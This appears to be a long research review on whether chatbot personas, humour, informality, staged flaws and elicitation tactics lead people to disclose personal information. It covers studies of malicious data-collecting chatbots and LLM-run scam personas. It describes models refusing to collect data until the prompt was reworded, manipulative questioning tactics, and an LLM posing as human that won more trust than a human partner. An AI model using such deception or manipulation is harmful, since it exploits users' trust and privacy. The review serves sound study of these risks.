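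The researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so something other than the extra weeks could account for part of the gap. Farewells were most common with moderately relationship-seeking chatbots but also fairly common with the coldest one, and average farewell rates did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. On companion apps, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), between 11 and 20 per cent of users say goodbye when they leave, but on some apps more than half do after longer conversations, so a farewell may partly reflect how long people have been talking.

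"Attachment" may also be too strong a word. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but that the evidence falls short of true attachment or addiction. Kirk and colleagues found worrying signs in only 23 per cent of participants, who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one would add one such case.

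### What people disclose

None of these experiments measured what people disclosed. The closest evidence is from Kirk and colleagues, who also asked participants each week whether they felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts with the chatbot. Relationship-seeking raised the average rating by about 2.5 points out of 100. The average across all versions was 68, much higher than the trial's other measures of attachment. By this measure, an operator who made Sam cold and formal would make the woman only slightly less willing to talk.

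The subject of the conversation made more difference than the persona. The researchers assigned half of the participants to talk about their emotions and personal lives and the other half to debate government policy. Those with personal topics were 6.7 points more comfortable sharing, and the gap grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth. A careers chatbot or a health app gives people a reason to bring up personal matters whether or not its persona is warm.

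Comfort is only a rough guide to behaviour, since Cox and colleagues found a difference in comfort but no significant difference in how much people wrote. Experiments that recorded what people disclosed have usually not varied warmth alone. Schuetzler and colleagues varied how well the chatbot's replies fitted the conversation, and Zhan and colleagues made sympathy part of a strategy for collecting data. Rahman and Desai cite a study in which users disclosed more personal information when a chatbot was about as assertive or submissive as they were. If that holds generally, no single warm persona would be best for drawing out every user.

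People can also reveal secrets without any sign that warmth is the cause. Gausen describes experiments in which 16,000 people played games of deception with AI systems. Players had an incentive to keep information from their partner if it was an AI, but the AI systems were still better than humans at getting secrets out of them. Gausen classes this ability as deception, separately from relationship-seeking.

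People trust a warm chatbot a little more than a cold one, but hardly more than an ordinary one. The claim that this trust then leads them to reveal more is still an assumption. Kadambi and colleagues, for example, list the sharing of personal information among the risks of anthropomorphism, but they did not measure it. They support the point by citing two law review articles and a paper that maps possible harms.

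Warmth could still increase disclosure without increasing trust, by keeping people talking. After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated themselves about 6 points out of 100 more likely to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers had fixed the schedule, so the trial could not show whether people would talk for longer or come back more often.

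## Do humour, informality and humanlike flaws lower people's guard?

Sam could seem harmless without being especially warm. If it wrote casually, made jokes or occasionally got a word wrong, the woman might stop thinking of it as part of a company that collects information about her. The evidence is strongest for informality, although it comes mainly from questionnaires rather than chatbots. Experiments on humour have mostly measured liking and bargaining, not disclosure. The case for humanlike flaws is the weakest, and some evidence suggests they put people off.

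### Informality

In *Strangers on a Plane*, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) tested whether people admit more when a survey looks frivolous. In one experiment, 200 students at Carnegie Mellon University used a laptop to answer the same 15 questions on matters such as drug use, sex and reading someone else's email. The researchers randomly gave each student one of three versions. The official version had the university's crest and a title naming its "Executive Council", the frivolous version had "How BAD Are U???" in red letters beside a cartoon devil, and the third was plain. All the students were told that researchers at the university were running the survey.

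On average, students admitted to 28 per cent of the behaviours in the frivolous version, 21 per cent in the plain one and 17 per cent in the official one. The gap between the plain and official versions could be due to chance, so the cartoon devil seems to have made students more open, rather than the crest making them more guarded.

The students confided in the frivolous site even though it looked less secure than the official one. The researchers showed both designs to another 30 students and asked how secure each would be for sensitive information. Over five questions, each scored from 1 to 7, the frivolous site got a total of 7.5 and the official one 20.9. Students could see the risk when asked about it, but it does not seem to have occurred to those who were answering questions about their sex lives.

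John and colleagues argue that this happens because people are unsure how much privacy they want, so they take cues from their surroundings. Anything that looks serious can remind them that an answer might have consequences, while a silly design does not prompt that worry. In terms of the privacy calculus, a silly design lowers the data risk people perceive.

Several results support this explanation. Students who used the frivolous version reported less concern about privacy afterwards (1.8 out of 5, against 2.3 for each of the other versions). In another experiment, students rated the questions as slightly less intrusive when the design was frivolous. They did not rate the behaviour itself as any "cooler", which counts against the idea that they were boasting. The design also made no significant difference to answers to harmless questions, such as whether students knew who their state senators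 were.

The last experiment tried to make some people worry about privacy before the survey. They had to pick out phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages that imitate a trusted sender, while others had to pick out endangered fish. People in the fish group still admitted more in the frivolous version of the survey, but those in the phishing group gave about the same answers in either version.

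| Experiment | Participants | Admissions, official design | Admissions, frivolous design | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three designs compared | 200 | 17% | 28% | 1.98 |
| Sensitive and harmless questions (sensitive only shown) | 180 | 26% | 33% | 1.52 |
| Phishing or fish task first (fish group only shown) | 769 in all | 29% | 33% | 1.17 |

Across all the answers, the frivolous design raised admissions by about two-thirds. The first ratio, of nearly two, overstates the change because it averages the ratios for the individual questions, so a rare admission counts as much as a common one. The share who admitted watching someone undress without their knowledge rose from 4.7 to 19.7 per cent, a ratio of 4.2, while the share who admitted looking at pornography rose from 67.7 to 81.7 per cent, a ratio of 1.2.

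The effect also shrank with each experiment, from 11 percentage points to 7 and then 4. The last figure is probably the safest guide to how an informal design affects people other than undergraduates, because that experiment was the largest and its participants were older, with an average age of 30.

Nobody could check whether the admissions were true. Students who saw the frivolous version said they had been less tempted to deny things they had done and no more tempted to admit to things they hadn't, but this is only their own account. The frivolous version drew out more admissions but did not make people more willing to identify themselves. At the end of the first of these surveys, 38 per cent of those who saw it gave an email address when asked, about the same as for the official version.

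John and colleagues also tested indirect questions on 890 visitors to the *New York Times* website. They asked some visitors directly whether they had done things such as cheating on their taxes. They asked the others to rate how unethical each act was, using one scale if they had done it and another if they had not. Choosing a scale gave the same information as answering yes or no, but the disclosure felt incidental to the rating. On the nine intrusive questions, the indirect method raised admissions from 19 to 24 per cent, and for tax cheating they rose from 12.9 to 21.7 per cent. Something similar happens with Sam, since the woman is working on her CV and reveals things about herself as a by-product.

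There is little direct evidence on the effect of a chatbot's tone, as distinct from a website's design. In *Fitting the Message to the Moment*, Rao, Taj and colleagues (2025) sent eight university students messages about managing stress for a week, using an LLM to adapt each message to an event in the student's calendar. In later interviews, students said they lost interest when messages were long, predictable or too formal, and one tended to ignore any that seemed generic. The researchers conclude that the formal tone lowered trust and made students less willing to disclose personal information.

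That conclusion goes further than the interviews, which are mainly about whether students read the messages and acted on them. The students also never saw a casual version for comparison. They complained partly that the messages sounded machine-written, whereas John and colleagues describe a worry about privacy. An official-looking form makes people careful because it seems serious, but a stiff chatbot may just bore them. Either effect would give an operator a reason to make Sam chatty, but only the form's effect has experimental support.

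### Humour

People may bargain less hard after laughing. *Humor 101* describes a 1981 experiment by Karen O'Quin and Joel Aronoff in which participants haggled over the price of a painting with a seller who was secretly working for the researchers. Buyers paid more when the seller jokingly offered to throw in a pet frog than when the seller made no joke. Paying more is a form of compliance, but the buyers had no secrets to give away, so the experiment doesn't show whether humour affects disclosure.

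*Sticks and Stones* (Bitterly, Yip and Schweitzer, 2016) reports three experiments in which even aggressive humour improved the joker's results in negotiations, apparently by making the two sides feel closer. It backfired when the joke was too offensive.

The people in those experiments were dealing with other people. *Effects of Humor in Task-Oriented Human-Computer Interaction and Computer-Mediated Communication* (Morkes, 2000) describes four experiments, part of a project with Hadyn Kernal and Clifford Nass, that also tried humour with a computer. Participants worked on a task at a networked computer while receiving comments the researchers had written in advance, and for some participants these included jokes. In two experiments participants believed the comments came from a person in another room, and in the other two they believed the comments came from a computer.

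Participants who thought their partner was a person liked it more when it joked, felt more similar to it, reported more cooperation and joked more themselves. The humour did not slow them down or reduce their effort. The results were broadly the same with a computer, although participants were less sociable, showed less amusement and felt less similar to it. Jokes that failed to amuse barely lowered most ratings, but participants replied less sociably when they believed a person had sent them.

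Returning a joke is a kind of reciprocity, and it was the closest thing to a measure of disclosure in these experiments. But people can joke without revealing anything. The comparison between human and computer partners is also less controlled than the comparison between jokes and no jokes, because it relies on separate experiments.

*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) reports a trial with an LLM that found less benefit from humour. In the experiment, 172 people asked a chatbot for film recommendations. Four groups used versions of GPT-4o instructed to joke in a friendly, aggressive or self-mocking way, or to be serious, and a fifth group used the same model with no personality instructions. Participants rated all three joking versions as clearly funnier than the other two but did not like them more.

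| Version of the chatbot | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Serious | 3.69 |
| No personality instructions | 3.68 |
| Friendly humour | 3.51 |
| Aggressive humour | 2.77 |

Only the aggressive version differed significantly from the others in the table. It also gave people less of a sense of being with someone than the friendly version did. Enjoyment did not differ significantly between the groups, and the self-mocking version did no better than the plain one on any of the three measures.

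The results may differ from those of the negotiation experiments because of the setting. Someone who wants a film recommendation has no need to get on with the chatbot, and may not take a machine's insults as banter between equals. The trial also excluded 45 of the original 217 participants because they had sent too few messages or finished in under 12 minutes, so it is a poor test of whether jokes keep people talking, which is one way humour could increase disclosure. It did not measure disclosure directly.

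A joke might draw out sensitive admissions as the cartoon devil did, by making it seem that nothing serious is at stake, even if it didn't make people like the chatbot more. This is a plausible extension of the work by John and colleagues, but an experiment would have to vary the jokes and count the admissions to establish it.

### Flaws in a chatbot that people know is a machine

The idea that mistakes can be endearing comes from a 1966 experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson, Ben Willerman and Joanne Floyd. They played students a recording of someone trying out for a quiz team. In some recordings he got 92 per cent of the questions right, and in others only 30 per cent. Some of the students also heard him spill coffee over himself. The spill made the brilliant candidate more likeable and the mediocre one less so. Psychologists call this the pratfall effect, and the usual explanation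 is that a very able person can seem remote until a clumsy moment makes them seem more human.

The effect therefore depends on the blunderer already seeming competent, and on what the blunder is. Spilling coffee has no bearing on whether someone knows the answers to a quiz. But if Sam misspelled the name of the woman's employer on her CV, it would be failing at the task she came to it for, which is more like getting the quiz questions wrong.

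Research on robots provides some evidence that a machine can benefit in the same way. In 2017 Nicole Mirnig and colleagues had 45 people answer a small humanoid robot's questions and build things from Lego on its instructions. The researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes with some participants, who liked it more than the others liked the faultless version. These participants did not find the robot less intelligent, which fits the pratfall effect. They did not find it more humanlike either.

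An experiment by Maha Salem and colleagues in 2015 had a different result. Forty people met a home-help robot that behaved either normally or erratically, then asked them to do odd things, such as throw away unopened letters and pour orange juice on a plant. People judged the erratic robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. They may have assumed that the researchers had approved the requests. The experiment suggests that faults need not reduce compliance, but it doesn't show that they increase it. Neither robot experiment tested whether people disclosed more.

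Slowness is the simplest humanlike imperfection for a text chatbot. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with an assistant that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each reply. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the thoughtfulness of the replies at 5.76 with the 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. The 9-second assistant also seemed slightly more useful than the 2-second one. Trust did not differ significantly, and people sent about as many messages whatever the delay.

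Of the 140 people who had noticed a delay, about 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 45 per cent said it had made little or no difference. When people know they are dealing with an AI, a pause therefore seems to help by making it look careful, which is nearly the opposite of a pratfall. Participants were writing slogans and advising imaginary colleagues, so the experiment does not show whether they would have confided more in a slower assistant.

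Other humanlike touches can seem false. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used an LLM to generate conversations between a simulated user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot had one companionlike habit, such as describing its emotions, mentioning a sister or calling the user "my darling". The researchers asked 628 people in the United States, and later 3,646 people in four countries, to rate the chatbots.

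In the larger study, the companionlike habits made chatbots seem less likeable, less trustworthy and even less humanlike. They also lowered affective trust, which covers people's willingness to make themselves vulnerable, for instance by disclosing something sensitive, though this effect was only just significant. All of these effects were very small, with coefficients between −0.03 and −0.06. Claims to have a relationship with the user or with other people lowered every rating. Reminding the user that the chatbot was an AI did not improve the ratings either, and in the American study it lowered likeability and trust in the chatbot as a source of information.

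The raters were reading someone else's conversation, so these results do not rule out an effect on actual users. A pet name that looks absurd to a rater may feel different to a lonely person who has been talking for an hour. However, people who talk to a chatbot themselves can also find it fake. In one trial, participants called a chatbot's shared stories inauthentic.

### Flaws that help a chatbot pass as human

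A spelling mistake serves a different purpose when the operator wants to hide that there is a chatbot. It only has to look like a mistake that a person would make and software usually wouldn't, so it doesn't need to be charming.

Earlier research gives mixed support for adding humanlike flaws to a chatbot. According to *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024), most studies of typing errors found that they made a chatbot seem less human, while delayed replies made it seem more human. Participants in the delay studies were told they were talking to a machine, so those studies didn't test whether people would mistake the chatbot for a person.

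In a small pilot, Zhou and Hu hid the identity of participants' chat partners. Participants sat in a virtual waiting room, then chatted about hobbies with three partners, all run by the same LLM. One partner typed quickly and smoothly, another hesitated, and the third hesitated and visibly went back to correct itself. Participants rated how humanlike each partner was from 1 to 5.

| Partner's typing | Human-likeness | Participants who liked it best |
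|---|---|---|
| Fast and smooth | 2.5 | 3 |
| Hesitant | 1.7 | 2 |
| Hesitant and self-correcting | 2.9 | 6 |

The researchers could analyse data from only 11 of their 20 recruits, and the differences in ratings were not statistically significant. Even the most convincing partner scored just below the middle of the scale. Some participants found its corrections natural, but one thought it was trying to mimic a human and called this "creepy".

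Participants also wrote most to the self-correcting partner, an average of 62 words compared with 49 to the hesitant one. This may reflect how much the chatbot wrote rather than a greater willingness to disclose, since people typed more when their partner typed more, whichever partner it was. The number of words the chatbot wrote accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the number participants wrote back. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because a longer conversation contains more words from both sides. It still suggests that an operator who wants people to write more might do as well by having the chatbot write more, without staged mistakes.

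Staged mistakes are also risky for the operator. Current LLMs rarely misspell anything unless told to, so once a user suspects they are talking to a machine, a typo that had seemed reassuring becomes evidence of deliberate deception. Passing as human in a long conversation takes more than convincing typing, though AI systems have done it.

An operator whose chatbot passes as human could still learn less about sensitive subjects if people fear a human's judgement more than a machine's. Typing errors that convinced the woman that Sam was a human recruiter might make her talk more about the warehouse but be more guarded about her back.

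## What happens when a chatbot is built to collect personal data?

In a trial presented at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium, a computer security conference, Zhan and colleagues instructed some chatbots to collect personal information and gave others no such instruction. They counted the personal details that 502 people disclosed to the chatbots, and also offered a form to another 50 people.

### How the trial worked

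The researchers made 12 chatbots by combining four sets of instructions with three freely downloadable models (Mistral 7B and a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3). They ran them on their university's computers so that no outside company would receive the conversations. Each participant talked to one randomly assigned chatbot, and each chatbot had 40 to 45 participants.

The benign chatbot had instructions only to chat. The direct chatbot asked openly for personal information throughout the conversation. The user-benefit chatbot dealt with the person's request before asking, on the theory that people will trade information for help. The reciprocal chatbot did the same and also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, accepted whatever the person felt and promised confidentiality. The reciprocity was loose, because the chatbot told other people's stories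 instead of sharing any of its own. The promise of confidentiality was only part of the persona, since the researchers kept the conversations for analysis.

All three models refused when the researchers simply told them to ask users for personal information, but complied when the researchers reworded the system prompt. GPT-4o, a commercial model, behaved similarly when the researchers tested the same prompts on scripted messages.

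Participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They earned $4 for about 20 minutes and knew only that the study concerned their experience of talking to a chatbot. They could talk about anything they liked, though the site suggested some ways to start. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire, learned the study's real purpose and could withdraw their data.

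A separate language model then searched the conversations for 103 categories of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. One of the researchers checked 60 conversations by hand and mostly agreed with its results (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The main measure was the number of items found, regardless of how sensitive they were.

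### How much people disclosed

The benign chatbot collected almost no personal data. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot collected significantly less than those two but significantly more than the benign one. People disclosed their age, hobbies and country most often, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions and income less often, either because they were more careful about them or because the chatbots seldom asked.

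Much of the gap between the benign chatbot and the others is probably due to how often they asked for personal information. The benign chatbot rarely asked for any in 85 per cent of its conversations. The other three asked about as often as one another, so comparing them is a better way to tell whether the manner of asking matters.

The trial gives little evidence on whether helping people first makes a chatbot better at collecting personal data, because the direct chatbots often behaved like the user-benefit ones. In 54 per cent of their conversations, the direct chatbots dealt with the person's request before asking for information, although nobody had instructed them to.

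The amount of personal information collected also depended on the model, with the large Llama collecting more than either of the smaller models. Mistral asked for personal information in the first two or three rounds, then tended to stop and just answer questions. The large Llama kept asking, sometimes for several things at once, which annoyed people. They felt that it asked for too much information, but they did not rate it as significantly riskier or less trustworthy than the smaller models.

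### The comparison with a form

The form asked for 14 personal details, such as age, income and religion, and ended with an open question. It promised a more personalised chat in return and said that every answer was optional. Only 12 of the 50 people (24 per cent) filled in any of it. By comparison, 97.5 per cent of the people who talked to the user-benefit chatbot built on the large Llama disclosed something, as did 93 per cent of those who talked to the reciprocal version. Across all the data-collecting chatbots, the figure was over 90 per cent.

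The chatbots also drew out more detail than the form did. Three people answered the form's open question, and one of them mentioned liking country music. A participant who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice told it how old the couple had been when they met, when they were getting married, and that the participant's mother, who had not agreed to share anything, opposed the match.

Some of this gap comes from the study's design. People could skip the whole form with a single click, but those talking to a chatbot had to refuse each question separately. The researchers also removed 30 people from the main trial for barely interacting with their chatbot, but counted those who skipped the form. That exclusion cannot explain much of the gap, because it averages only two or three people per chatbot. Adding three silent people to the 43 who used the reciprocal version would lower its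 share from 93 to 87 per cent.

Zhan and colleagues also make a less fair comparison. They set the 6 per cent of people who completed every field of the form against the average share of questions that people answered for the two chatbots (84 and 88 per cent). Someone who answered nine questions out of ten would raise a chatbot's average but would not count towards the form's 6 per cent.

The answers on the form were not especially reliable either. Four people gave false details, including all three who completed every field, so only eight of the 50 gave accurate information about themselves.

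### Fewer answers, but more of them true

In the trial, the direct and user-benefit chatbots collected more data than the sympathetic, or reciprocal, chatbot. The paper describes reciprocal strategies as the most effective, which can give the impression that they collected the most. King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), repeats this description without mentioning that the other two collected more. Zhan and colleagues are clearer in their discussion of the trial's limitations, writing that reciprocal chatbots draw out less data but more truthful data. Reciprocal chatbots may not collect less with every model, however. The researchers chose the reciprocal version of the large Llama for the comparison with the form because it was one of the two most successful chatbots at getting people to disclose.

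People did not mind the reciprocal chatbot, which was its advantage. They trusted it about as much as the benign one and found its questions about as relevant and justified. They rated the direct and user-benefit chatbots as riskier and felt that both asked for too much. *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, a summary by the researchers' laboratory, HASP Lab, adds that many participants did not realise the chatbot was steering them towards personal topics. The questionnaire covered perceived risk, trust and the relevance of the questions. This is slightly different from noticing the steering, because a person can notice that a chatbot is curious and see no harm in it.

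Participants also said whether they had given false information, and the researchers checked some of these statements against Prolific's records. In a sample of 70 people who admitted giving false answers, 41 had mentioned something that could be checked, and 40 of them had given false information. Among 70 people who said they had been truthful, 20 had mentioned something that could be checked, and 17 of them had told the truth.

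| Chatbot | Personal information collected | Share of the 40 confirmed fakers |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | 7.5% (3 people) |
| Direct | Most | 40% (16 people) |
| User-benefit | About the same as direct | 42.5% (17 people) |
| Reciprocal | Less than direct or user-benefit, more than benign | 10% (4 people) |

Of the people who gave false information, 42.5 per cent had used the user-benefit chatbot, which does not mean that 42.5 per cent of that chatbot's users lied. The benign chatbot's low share is unsurprising, since people rarely have reason to lie when they aren't asked for personal information. The reciprocal chatbot's low share is more informative, because it asked about as often as the direct and user-benefit ones. But the records covered only basic facts such as age, gender, country and employment, so an invented illness would have gone unnoticed.

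Many of these people seem to have lied to protect themselves. One gave a first name and added that it was fictitious for safety. Others answered vaguely, giving an age range, "Europe" instead of a country, or "a small city" instead of its name. Many falsified details that Prolific already held and the researchers could look up. They seem to have been reacting to the chatbot's questions more than thinking about who might end up with the answers.

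Questions that did not fit the conversation caused particular trouble. When one participant wanted advice about changing jobs, the user-benefit chatbot asked for their name and age. The participant had expected questions about skills and had to repeat the original request to return to the topic. People expressed discomfort in 34 per cent of conversations with the direct chatbots and 19 per cent of those with the user-benefit ones. One said it felt like an interrogation. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few people found its stories artificial. Sam would probably have provoked few lies too, since the answer to each of its questions had an obvious use on a CV.

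Whether an operator should prefer more answers or truer ones depends on what a false answer costs. Suppose a chatbot collects n items, of which a share q are true. Each true item is worth v to the operator, and acting on a false one costs c. The total value is then

V = n × [q × v − (1 − q) × c]

In an invented example, a direct chatbot collects 10 items, 60 per cent of them true, and a reciprocal one collects 7, 95 per cent of them true. If a true item adds 1 to the value of the data and a false one subtracts 1, the direct chatbot's data is worth 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2, and the reciprocal chatbot's is worth 7 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 6.3. If false items subtract nothing, the two values are close, at 6 and 6.65. If false items subtract nothing and 80 per cent of the direct chatbot's items were true, its data would be worth more than the reciprocal chatbot's, at 8 compared with 6.65.

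Quantity may suit advertisers well enough, because being wrong about someone's hobby wastes only one advertisement. A fraudster who gets the name of a victim's employer wrong may lose the victim. Accuracy matters even more to someone who needs several facts to be right at once. Using the same invented shares of true answers, and if each answer's truth is independent of the others, three facts would all be true 22 per cent of the time for the direct chatbot (0.6³) and 86 per cent for the reciprocal one (0.95³). In reality, people who lie about one thing probably lie about others, so the direct chatbot's operator would have some accurate profiles, some worthless ones and no easy way to tell them apart.

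### The claim of "12.5 times more"

According to a King's College London press release, malicious chatbots can lead users to reveal up to 12.5 times more of their personal information. The release does not explain the calculation. The number does not appear in the text of the paper, in the slides Zhan and colleagues presented under much the same title, or in HASP Lab's summary.

The figure is most likely based on a ratio between the average number of items that one of the data-collecting chatbots obtained and the average for a benign one. "Up to" suggests that it is the largest of several such ratios. If so, a small change in the benign chatbot's average could change the figure a lot, because the benign chatbots collected close to nothing. To use invented figures again, 10 items against 0.8 gives a ratio of 12.5. If the benign chatbot had collected 0.4 items instead, the ratio would have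 been 25, even though the data-collecting chatbot had obtained no more.

Such a ratio would also include the lies, since the software counted every item it found, true or not. The press release gives no sign of which chatbot the 12.5 comes from, but it goes on to describe the reciprocal chatbots as the most effective, so readers may assume that the figure refers to them.

### Going after one particular fact

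The chatbots in that trial took whatever personal information they could get, but some operators want a particular fact, such as where a person works or how much they can afford to spend. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could get a chosen type of fact without arousing suspicion. They recruited 84 people and used three models (GPT-4o and two sizes of the Chinese model Qwen) in three kinds of task.

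Some versions of the chatbot used tactics that human elicitors would recognise. They moved gradually from a harmless topic to a sensitive one, stated a wrong assumption that the person would want to correct, mentioned what other people do, or gave a misleading reason for a question. An adaptive version switched between these tactics depending on how the person responded. A baseline version tried to collect information unobtrusively without a particular tactic.

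The tactics raised the rate at which people disclosed the targeted fact by 205.4 per cent, roughly tripling it. The adaptive version did best, with an average success rate of 73.3 per cent. The average for all the tactics cannot be higher than the rate for the best one, so the baseline rate was at most about 24 per cent (73.3 ÷ 3.054).

When the chatbot sought any private information rather than particular facts, the tactics raised disclosure by only 60.6 per cent. This does not necessarily mean they were less effective. Zhang and colleagues report that the version without tactics obtained private information in 54.8 per cent of cases. That figure is too high to be the baseline for the targeted facts, so it presumably refers to private information of any kind. A rate of 54.8 per cent can rise by at most 82 per cent before it reaches 100 per cent, so it could not have tripled.

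The three models did about equally well, but how often the chatbot got the targeted fact clearly depended on the task. Participants often reasoned that the chatbot had to ask its questions to give good advice, and they rated the manipulative versions as more empathetic and trustworthy. This fits Zhan and colleagues' observation that their own participants became guarded when a career chatbot asked for a name, but relaxed when the question seemed relevant to the task.

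Only 84 people covered three models, three tasks and several tactics, so few people tried each combination and the ranking of the tactics is uncertain. The definition of success is a bigger problem, because an attempt succeeded if the person disclosed information of the targeted type, and an invented answer could count. Given how often people lied to the blunter chatbots in the larger trial, some of the answers counted in the 73.3 per cent may be false. The high trust ratings suggest that people lied less often here, but they do not measure lying.

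### What a chatbot can learn without being told

A false or vague answer protects only the information a person was asked for. A participant who gave a false name could still describe a job, a family and a town accurately enough for a model to work out the rest. Zhan and colleagues warn that giving false details may make people feel safer than they are, and note that little research has looked at how well models make inferences from partly false information.

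The researchers had trouble anonymising the conversations when they considered publishing them. Participants had consented to the release of anonymised versions, and replacing details such as an address with a placeholder was possible, but the researchers could not disguise a person's career history. The year of a doctorate, a promotion and a move to a company may together identify one person, even without a name. The researchers decided to keep the conversations private.

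*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested how much personal information a model could gather from 240 artificial conversations about mental health. The model found an average of nine personal attributes in each conversation, or 43 per cent of those it was looking for, and its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time. It did better on demographic and economic attributes (80.4 per cent) than on mental health (74.6 per cent), although the conversations disclosed those attributes less often. A person who describes their anxiety to a chatbot may not expect the conversation to reveal details of their finances as well.

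Artificial conversations might contain clearer clues than real ones, so the researchers compared theirs with HOPE, an existing collection of counselling conversations. Both sets had about nine attributes per conversation, but they differed in which attributes came up. The model was also wrong on nearly a quarter of its first guesses, and people cannot correct guesses about their health or income that they never see.

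A model can also extract secrets from people who are trying to keep them, as the AI Security Institute's games of deception showed. Gausen calls the AI systems "superhuman" at this in the games, but gives no success rates, so it is unclear how large their advantage was.

The games are a useful complement to trials in which people had no particular reason to hold back, because players had an incentive to keep secrets from an AI. But that incentive applied only when the partner was an AI, so a player who mistook the AI for a human had no reason to be careful. An AI could therefore win by asking clever questions, drawing conclusions from evasive answers or passing as human. A secret in a game is also easier to reveal than a medical diagnosis.

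### What paid participants can show about real users

People in a university study may be less careful with personal information than they would be elsewhere. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that participants' trust in the researchers may have carried over to the chatbots. Participants were also paid to have a conversation, and a personal question gives someone with nothing to say a topic. A real user who dislikes a question can close the window without losing anything.

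Other features of the trial could have made people disclose less than real users would. Most participants presumably had no pressing problem to solve, whereas the woman talking to Sam needed a job. They talked to the chatbot only once, so it could not build on earlier conversations. Each had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific, and nearly all had used ChatGPT, so they may have been quicker than most people to spot a question that served no purpose.

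These influences have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is stronger. The share of participants who disclosed something to the data-collecting chatbots, over 90 per cent, is therefore a poor estimate for the public. The differences between the chatbots are probably more reliable, because all the participants received the same payment and had the same reasons to trust the university. Many participants lied to the direct and user-benefit chatbots, which suggests that they did not feel entirely safe.

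Research on persuasion gives a reason for caution about laboratory results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI systems now beat expert humans at changing people's minds in experiments, but that there is no evidence of this power outside the laboratory. The comparison with disclosure is imperfect, because a persuader has to overcome people's existing opinions and competing messages, while a chatbot that collects data only has to get an answer to its next question. Evidence is lacking on how much more information real users would give a chatbot built to collect it than an ordinary one.

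Neither trial shows that a friendly tone caused its results. The reciprocal chatbot of Zhan and colleagues differed from the user-benefit one in its sympathy, its stories and its promise of confidentiality, and the promise alone could have lowered the perceived data risk. The reciprocal chatbot's follow-up questions were also more closely tied to what the person had just said, which participants praised. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the tactics changed what the chatbot asked and when, as well as how it sounded. If relevance and timing account for most of the disclosure, a version of Sam with no warmth could have learned about the woman's back by asking what kind of work she was able to do.

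## Can an AI keep up a false identity and win trust?

The participants in those trials knew they were talking to a chatbot, even if they did not know its purpose. A chatbot that poses as a person must also hide that it is a chatbot. Suppose the recruitment website is a fraud and Sam, posing as a human recruiter, asks the woman for a scan of her passport. To get it, Sam needs a plausible identity, consistent answers, some information about her situation and a believable reason for asking.

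An LLM can supply much of this from text alone. It can invent a career for Sam, tell the woman that employers have to check who they are hiring, and learn about her situation from what she writes, as it did with her age. It cannot supply outside evidence, such as a phone number that somebody answers or a face on a video call, so the operator has to find that elsewhere. Staying consistent over several weeks is also a problem, because other software has to record what Sam has said and pass it back to the model.

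### The division of labour in a scam

Human fraudsters also have to keep up a false identity and win trust. One trafficking survivor, forced by a gang in Myanmar to run romance-baiting scams, posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry. That job suited the role because most men would not ask for details about it.

The survivor was one of 145 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed between 2022 and 2025. Most (115) were low-level workers, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also spoke to five victims, one of whom had long refused to invest. The scammer praised the victim's caution, apologised for any discomfort, and then asked for help managing his own account, which was an easier request to accept.

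According to the insiders, low-level workers find the targets and win their trust, then hand them over to senior staff, who take the money. In one division in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the roughly 300 staff worked on finding targets and building trust. The paper's abstract presents this figure as the share of all scam labour that LLMs could readily take over. One division's staffing is weak evidence for that, although 127 of the 145 insiders described similar handovers. The figure is also a share of staff, not of work, and these workers did other jobs too, such as setting up accounts.

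The researchers found their interviewees through aid groups, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how such operations work than of how common any practice is. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said ChatGPT was used, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Nobody described a scam in which software built trust entirely by itself.

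### A week with a false friend

The week-long experiment tested whether an LLM could do that part of the work. The researchers told participants that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a study of how relationships form online. One partner was a university employee and the other was an LLM, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both had similar personas and followed daily plans based on real scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. The researchers asked participants to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day.

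The LLM ran inside software that summarised each day's chat for use the next day, delayed its replies, added small typos and restarted lapsed conversations. The experiment did not test these features separately, so it cannot show whether the typos helped.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a mobile app. Both apps were harmless, and installing one stood in for the fraudulent investment a real scammer would propose.

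Participants trusted the LLM more overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least that large would turn up in about seven of every 1,000 experiments. The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004), which includes whether participants felt able to confide in their partner. The difference in reliability, such as keeping promises, could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

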